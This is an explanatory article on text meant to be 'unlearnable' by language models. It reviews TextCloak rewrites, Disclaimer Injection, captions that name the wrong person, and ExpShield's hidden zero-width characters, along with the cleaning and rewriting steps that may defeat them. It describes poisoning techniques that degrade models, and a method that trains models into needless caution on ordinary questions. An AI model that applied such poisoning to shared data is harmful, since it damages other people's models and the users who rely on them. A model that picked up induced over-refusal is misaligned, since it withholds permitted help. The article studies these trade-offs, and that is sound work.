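TextCloak's rewritten texts pass for normal ones. Judges gave them 2.82 out of 3 for freedom from signs of tampering, close to the 2.92 of the originals and well above the 2.25 that the same judges gave the 2023 word edits. In the one example that the paper prints in full, the rewriter added the phrase "After locating the other endpoint" to a geometry problem.

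An experiment that removed parts of the reward raises doubts about why the method works. The scores are again accuracy on clean questions, and the last column gives the average similarity to the original texts:

| Reward | School science | Mathematics | Medical exams | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damage, meaning and naturalness | 42.7 | 34.5 | 41.2 | 0.96 |
| Meaning and naturalness only | 74.4 | 35.3 | 47.0 | 0.96 |
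| Damage only | 89.6 | 37.6 | 63.6 | 0.12 |
| None (untrained rewriter) | 81.8 | 36.3 | 64.7 | 0.91 |

A rewriter free to write anything produced text that had almost no relation to the original and hardly hurt the model, though it should have done the most harm if the reward for damage were accurate. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the rewards for meaning and naturalness keep the rewriter from exploiting flaws in the damage score. Such flaws are likely, because a text that harms the surrogate after one step may have no lasting effect over a whole training run, and a test of eight questions (four for programming) is noisy. The damage reward clearly mattered for school science. On the medical questions, however, a rewriter that got no reward for damage did nearly as much harm as the full method, and nobody has explained what causes that harm.

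### Other models and countermeasures

TextCloak also worked on the eight models that were not used to make the rewrites. It lowered the score in all 24 combinations of task and model, by about 16 points on average, and in 21 of them it lowered the score more than either kind of random token did. The size of the effect is hard to predict. On school science, Qwen3-14B lost 11 points and Phi-4 lost 46.

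The harm also depends on how the trainer fine-tunes. It was greatest when the trainer kept the model's parameters fixed and trained only a short sequence of vectors placed in front of the input. It was smaller when the trainer updated every parameter, which costs more, so a trainer with more money may also be able to train a better model on the protected text.

Zhao and colleagues then tried lower-casing the protected text, stripping its whitespace, removing its punctuation and paraphrasing it before training. They also tried adversarial training, the countermeasure that defeats error-minimising noise on images. They report that TextCloak kept working against all of these. Adversarial training helped the trainer most and removing punctuation helped least, although the results appear only as a chart. Paraphrasing would easily remove a stray "piston", but a faithful paraphrase of the geometry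 problem would probably keep the added step, because it is part of what the text means.

Another limit is the data and computing time the rewriter needs. It trains on the corpus it will protect, along with a small set of clean examples for measuring the damage. These corpora had about 1,200 examples each, except the programming corpus, which had only 100. Training took between 1.5 and 20 hours on one A100, a data-centre graphics card, after which a rewrite took at most 1.6 seconds per example. A publisher of exam questions could manage this, but someone who posts a few reviews a year has too little text to train on. It's also unclear whether a rewriter trained on one corpus can protect another.

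### Why a fifth of the texts is enough

Mixing in clean data largely cancels the protection of images, but TextCloak's protection of text seems to survive it. Zhao and colleagues mixed 200 protected school science questions with 800 from a similar clean collection. Accuracy was 40.8%, compared with 91.2% when all the questions were clean. On medical questions, it was 32.0%, compared with 62.7%. When the other 800 questions were instead clean copies from the same dataset, accuracy was still only 49.2% on school science and 31.3% on medical questions.

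The difference probably lies in what the model learns from the protected examples. The shortcut in a noised picture is useless on clean pictures, but it doesn't contradict anything the network learns from them, so the network can still learn from the clean pictures. TextCloak instead selects rewrites that should each move the parameters in a direction that makes clean questions harder, so training on the protected texts counteracts training on the clean ones.

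That explains why dilution helps less, but not why 200 questions should outweigh 800. As the model gets worse, its loss on the clean questions rises, so they should correct it more strongly. The protected texts may change the format of the model's answers so that the scoring program no longer recognises correct ones, as probably happened with Phi-4 before fine-tuning. Zhao and colleagues do not describe the wrong answers, but reading a few dozen would show whether the format is at fault. If it is, a trainer could fix it easily.

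A fifth is also the smallest share they tested. One user's posts would make up far less than a fifth of a large company's data, so the result applies to publishers whose texts form a substantial part of a fine-tuning set.

### Setting off a model's caution

Chatbot makers train their models to refuse dangerous requests and to add warnings on sensitive subjects. This *safety training* gives many commercial models similar reactions, which a text's owner can exploit without seeing any model's parameters. Zhang and Sun's tests showed that small word changes have little effect on a large model. Their method, Disclaimer Injection, adds sentences to each text that resemble a safety notice and tend to trigger cautious behaviour.

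A model fine-tuned on such texts learns to be unnecessarily cautious. Zhang and Sun found that the layers most involved in safety behaviour stayed active even on ordinary questions, which interfered with the task. Models trained on the altered texts did substantially worse than models trained on the originals. The method needs no labels, so it could cover open-ended writing as well as reviews and news.

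Readers can see the added sentences, however, and a disclaimer that looks normal under a medical article would look odd in the middle of a recipe or a love poem. Trainers can see them too, and can easily filter repeated boilerplate out of a corpus. The protection also relies on the model's safety training. A *base model*, which has only been pretrained, should have much less of the caution that these sentences trigger, and a developer who trains a model to be less wary of harmless questions would weaken the protection by accident.

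### Captions that name someone else

For pictures, ordinary words can protect better than noise. Yi, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *The Pen Is Mightier Than the Pixel*, left photographs of Donald Trump unchanged and had a language model rewrite their captions. The new captions no longer mentioned Trump and named Joe Biden instead. They then fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5 7B, a model that answers questions about images, on these pairs together with a general collection of captioned pictures. On 200 other photographs of Trump, the model identified him correctly this often:

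| Photographs of Trump in training | Clean captions | Error-minimising noise | Captions naming only Biden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 97% | 95% | 0% |
| 20 | 96.5% | 90% | 0% |
| 10 | 87.5% | 81% | 22.5% |

Captions that named both men hardly helped, as identification was still 91% at 20 photographs. The stronger version also worked on 10 of 11 pairs of film stars, reducing identification to 0%. Adding noise to the pictures as well usually made it much less effective.

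Someone who sees a photograph of Trump above a caption that mentions only Biden would probably think the caption was wrong, though Yi and colleagues say that the captions contain no misinformation. The tests also seem to have included no correctly captioned photographs of Trump. A private person whose friends tag her by name would have less control.

### Protection or sabotage

When someone trains on a protected text against the owner's wishes, some of these methods only keep the model from improving, while others also make it worse than it was before. TextCloak lowered Qwen3-8B's average from 58.3% before training to 51.7%, and RegText pushed models below their starting scores in half of its tests. Java and colleagues say unlearnable data differs from data poisoning in aiming to stop a model from learning meaningful features, yet they also count a fall below the starting score as a success.

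The dilution result makes the problem more serious. The 800 clean questions may have come from someone who was happy to share them, or the trainer may have paid for them. The owner of the other 200 has no claim to the clean questions, but made them nearly worthless for training. Some of this may be unavoidable, because a method that holds up against dilution has to cancel the benefit of other people's data. If protected text only taught the model nothing, the clean questions would still improve it, as clean pictures do.

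Protecting text this way can also hurt people who had no part in scraping it. In the Polarity experiment, the test tasks differed from the training tasks, so the fall in Llama's score shows that the damage can spread beyond the protected material. A model that answers fewer medical questions correctly is a risk to the people who consult it. The captions can do a further kind of harm, because a model that calls one person by another's name has learned something false about both.

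Zhao and colleagues' ethics statement acknowledges that TextCloak could damage legitimate models if someone applied it to shared data, and advises using it only on data whose use the owner has a right to restrict. TextCloak's reward grows without limit as the surrogate gets worse. A less aggressive version could cap the reward once the surrogate does no better than it did before fine-tuning.

The best argument for text that harms the model is deterrence. Useless text wastes only some of a trainer's computing time, while harmful text gives the trainer a reason to ask permission or leave the source alone. But harm is also easier to notice, because a trainer who compares models trained with and without a source will see a 20-point drop and can then remove that source.

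An owner who only wants to keep text out of training sets could publish a notice saying that the text damages models, since the owner would be happy for trainers to skip it. Somebody who hopes to damage a competitor's model would have to keep the text's effect secret.

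## Does the idea apply when text is scraped for pretraining?

Pretraining has no labels. The model reads a text from left to right and predicts every token from the ones before it, so the text is both the question and the answer. The loss is an average over all T tokens:

L = −(1/T) · Σ ln p(x_t | x_1, …, x_(t−1))

Here p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next.

The label hint "@" worked on BERT because the loss depended only on predicting the label, so BERT never had to predict the "@". In pretraining, the model has to predict whatever the owner inserts, along with every word of the review. To lower the loss, the owner therefore has to make the text itself more predictable.

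### What a random code costs

Suppose a holiday flat's web page gives guests the side-door code, 4071, which the landlord picked at random. A model that has never seen the code can do no better, on average, than give each digit a probability of 1/10. Its loss on the four digits is then 4 × ln 10, or about 9.2 *nats*, the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural. A model might happen to favour 4071, but it would then give other codes less probability, so its average loss over all 10,000 possible codes would still be at least 9.2 nats.

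The landlord can try different wordings. All the figures here are invented except the 9.2:

| Text on the page | Loss on the code, in nats |
|---|---|
| The code for the side door is 4071. | 12 |
| The side door has a four-digit code, which is 4071. | 9.2 |
| The side door has a four-digit code, which is 4071. Again, that's 4071. | 9.2, then 0.2 |
| The side door has a four-digit code: four, zero, seven, one (4071). | 9.2 for the words, 0.2 for the digits |

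In the first row, the model gave only a 6% chance that a four-digit number would come next, which adds 2.8 nats to the loss. Announcing the code removes this extra loss, but no wording gets the loss below 9.2 nats. Repeating the code makes the loss low only on the second copy, because the model can copy it from a few words earlier. By then, the first copy has already pushed the model strongly to learn the code.

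Padding the page with easy words would lower the average loss per token but wouldn't change the 9.2 nats. It also wouldn't make the code count for less in training, because trainers join documents end to end and cut them into fixed-length sequences, so the padding only displaces other text.

The same is true of a diagnosis, a surname or anything else a reader could not have guessed. Error-minimising edits can lower the loss on these details only by removing them, and then readers can't see them either. The owner can still make the surrounding wording more ordinary, but the wording may be what a novelist wants to protect.

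Training pushes the model to learn the code, but the model may not retain it, especially if it trains on the page only once.

### Text that only the scraper sees

A browser applies a page's formatting when it displays the text, while a scraper usually works from the underlying code. The owner can therefore add text in font size zero, or zero-width characters, which take up no space on the screen. Because readers don't see these additions, the owner can change far more than one word per text.

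Hidden text doesn't remove the 9.2 nats of loss. If the landlord hides a copy of the code higher up the page, the model can predict the visible copy from it, but the loss then falls on the hidden copy. Hiding several false codes might work better, since the model couldn't distinguish the real one, but this would protect the code by adding false information, without lowering the loss.

In *ExpShield*, Liu, Tran and colleagues (2026) developed hidden text into a full method. Their goal is to stop a model from memorising one particular text, not to make the model worse in general. They assume that the text is not widely copied elsewhere. The owner may add only content that readers cannot see, and its length relative to the original text is limited to a budget b.

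They measure memorisation with *membership inference*, in which an attacker guesses from a model's loss whether it trained on a given text. The results come as an AUC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For single texts they propose a measure called *instance exploitation*:

exposure = −ln(rank / number of candidates)

exploitation = exposure after training on the text − exposure after training on everything else

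The rank is the text's position when the candidates are sorted from lowest loss to highest. As an invented example, suppose there are 1,000 candidate messages. A model that never saw the message ranks it 400th, and a model that trained on it ranks it 4th. The exposures are 0.9 and 5.5, so the exploitation is the difference, 4.6, or ln 100. An exploitation of zero would mean that training had made the message no easier to guess.

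Liu and colleagues suspected that a model memorises a text mainly through the tokens that are hardest to predict, such as the digits of a code. When they deleted the hardest 40% of tokens from the training texts, the AUC of one attack fell from 0.83 to 0.56. Deleting a random 40% reduced it only to 0.68.

ExpShield therefore targets the hard tokens, which the owner finds with GPT-2. Some versions insert hidden tokens before the hard tokens, but the most effective version puts an invisible character inside them. With GPT-2's tokeniser, this turns "language" from one token into four, so the model trains on an odd sequence of fragments and learns less about the normal word in that position.

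### What ExpShield achieves

These are the AUCs of the best attack on each model, after fine-tuning:

| Model and texts | No protection | Random hidden tokens, b = 0.4 | Split words, b = 0.4 | Split words, b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, doctor–patient conversations | 0.888 | 0.695 | 0.594 | 0.590 |
| OPT-350M, Enron emails | 0.997 | 0.986 | 0.892 | 0.684 |
| Llama 2 7B, doctor–patient conversations | 0.986 | 0.852 | 0.753 | 0.630 |

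The method also worked on an image-captioning model, where splitting words reduced the AUC from 1.000 to 0.551 at the smaller budget. Liu and colleagues then let the attacker supply a pretrained model prepared to memorise its fine-tuning data. Splitting words with a budget of 1 still reduced the AUC for GPT-2 from 0.953 to 0.550. In a similar test at the smaller budget, every protected text had an exploitation below 0.5, so training improved its rank by a factor of at most 1.65.

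Protecting text from the larger models required the larger budget, which allows roughly as much hidden material as there is text. The models still learned something, either from the protected texts or from the unprotected fifth of the training set. GPT-2's average loss on the original wording was 4.22 before training. It fell to 3.59 after training on clean text and to 4.02 after training on texts with the full budget, a drop about a third as large.

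The tests measure whether the model recognises or reproduces exact wording, not whether it has learned the facts. A model trained on a sentence with split words might still be able to answer a question about its content.

ExpShield also doesn't hide that a model trained on the text. The attacks in the table used the original wording, but anyone can download the web version, which contains the hidden additions. Liu and colleagues show that these additions can serve as a watermark, and a test for them identified the trained models with very high confidence. This is more useful to an owner who wants proof of misuse than to one who wants secrecy.

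Liu and colleagues assume a trainer who ignores crawling rules but does not try to strip out the protection. They argue that stripping it would take hundreds of billions of checks. This argument is weak, because pretraining does far more arithmetic on each token than a check requires. A single pass through the data can remove all zero-width characters. Text hidden by formatting is harder to remove cleanly, but the owner can add it only with control of the page's code, so it won't work in a social media post.

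### Tying the text to a cue

Hidden text could also change what the model associates with the code without changing the loss. When the model first trains on 4071, it learns to predict those digits from their context. If an odd hidden phrase comes just before them, the model partly learns to predict them from that phrase. It might then fail to produce the code when asked about the side door without the phrase. Zhao and colleagues' method for captioned pictures similarly draws the model's attention to an inserted phrase.

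ExpShield offers a small test of this idea. Liu and colleagues used a search to choose hidden tokens amounting to only 1% of the text, then fine-tuned GPT-2:

| How they chose the hidden tokens | AUC |
|---|---|
| No hidden tokens | 0.888 |
| At random | 0.881 |
| To make the hidden tokens themselves predictable | 0.837 |
| To make the hard token that follows predictable | 0.782 |
| To make both unpredictable | 0.788 |

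Making the next token predictable is the closest equivalent to error-minimising noise for text without labels. It clearly worked better than random tokens, but making everything harder to predict worked just as well. The benefit seems to come from giving the model something else to rely on, whether the loss rises or falls.

Even in this best case for hidden text, the model still learns the code, and someone who finds the phrase on the page can use it as a prompt. The protection would also weaken if the code appeared elsewhere without the phrase.

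### What happens at pretraining scale

Nobody appears to have pretrained a language model on unlearnable text. Liu and colleagues used fine-tuning in all their tests, and Zhao and colleagues' threat model for TextCloak covers only fine-tuning.

The closest experiments insert ordinary text into pretraining data and measure what the model remembers. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with one and eight billion parameters on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens, inserting book passages, test questions and invented biographies between 0 and 256 times each. The models remembered a text less well when the corpus was larger. By the end of training, they had forgotten texts that appeared only in the first quarter.

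A large model may retain little of a text that appears only once on the web, even if the text is unprotected. It is more likely to retain text that many sites copy, and the owner cannot alter all the copies.

Wei and colleagues also trained models on differently worded versions of the same biographies, and the facts still leaked. When the attacker knew only the person's name and the biography had appeared many times, the larger model leaked more after training on paraphrases than on exact copies. Changing the wording, which is most of what a text owner can do, may therefore do little to protect private facts.

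*Copyright Traps for Large Language Models* (2024) comes closer to something an owner could do. It describes inserting odd sequences into books before a 1.3-billion-parameter model was pretrained on three trillion tokens. The sequences were meant to reveal whether the model had trained on a book, not to stop it from learning the contents.

### From web page to training data

A method that worked in a laboratory would still have to survive the trainer's data cleaning. Li, Eichler and colleagues (2025) tested 130 invisible characters in *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* and found that most survived. LinkedIn, Reddit, Wikipedia and GitHub preserved all 130, though sometimes in an escaped form. The researchers also rebuilt six public cleaning pipelines, and only one removed any of the characters, taking out seven. Some pipelines might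 give the affected texts a low quality score and drop them, which would suit an owner who does not want a model to train on them.

Other filters are stricter. *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge* (2025) found that at least one common filter caught inserted random strings or repeated templates, while plausible invented facts passed them all. Its basic cleaning also deleted non-English characters, which would probably include zero-width spaces. In *ReScraper*, Yu, Yan and colleagues (2026) applied three standard sets of rules to 17.7 billion tokens of crawled text, and the rules kept only 5 to 7 billion. They replace these rules with a small language model that can delete a page, cut lines and phrases from it, or rewrite it. Such a model could learn to cut hidden filler as noise.

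Rewriting is probably the biggest obstacle, because it replaces the owner's wording altogether. *Recycling the Web* (2025) uses Llama 3.3 70B to rewrite every document in its starting collection. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) has a model turn web pages into Wikipedia-style prose or questions and answers. The rewriting method in *BeyondWeb* (2025) is already part of the system behind a seven-trillion-token training set for a commercial model.

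By October 2026, Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) described rewrites as a standard ingredient of pretraining data in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*. In their largest runs, the model predicted general web text best when 32% of its training tokens were rewrites. They turned each document into a tutorial, a table, an FAQ or a mathematical explanation. The landlord's page might become "What is the code for the side door? 4071." The split words and hidden phrases would probably vanish, and the code would remain. Paraphrasing did not defeat TextCloak in fine-tuning, but a faithful paraphrase of a question is a much smaller change than turning a page into a table.

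Apart from cleaning, another obstacle is how little of the training data one author contributes. A 100,000-word novel is about 130,000 tokens, roughly one part in 115 million of the text that Llama 3.1 405B trained on, so a single author cannot damage the model. Clean data already overwhelms protected images even when they make up a far larger share of the training set. Wei and colleagues inserted about 80 million tokens, equivalent to some 600 novels, without any measurable loss of general ability.

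The other obstacle is that web archives hold old, unprotected copies. Roberts and colleagues kept only web archives dated before 2023, to avoid text written by language models. If someone started protecting her blog in 2026, it would not affect that corpus, and her older posts would be in the archives unprotected. Deduplication, which removes repeated documents, would not reliably help, since it could keep the old copy and discard the new one.

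### Unlearnable text is still readable

Even perfect protection against training would not make a text private. A chatbot that searches the web can fetch the landlord's page and put it in the model's prompt, and anyone can paste the page in themselves. The model can then answer a question about the side door without any change to its parameters. It does this by copying the code from earlier in its input, which is the same ability that made the second "4071" easy to predict.

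As with face recognition, a company can also apply a model trained on other people's data to an owner's posts, for instance to guess her age or politics. To prevent these uses, the owner has to keep her text away from the model, for instance behind a login.
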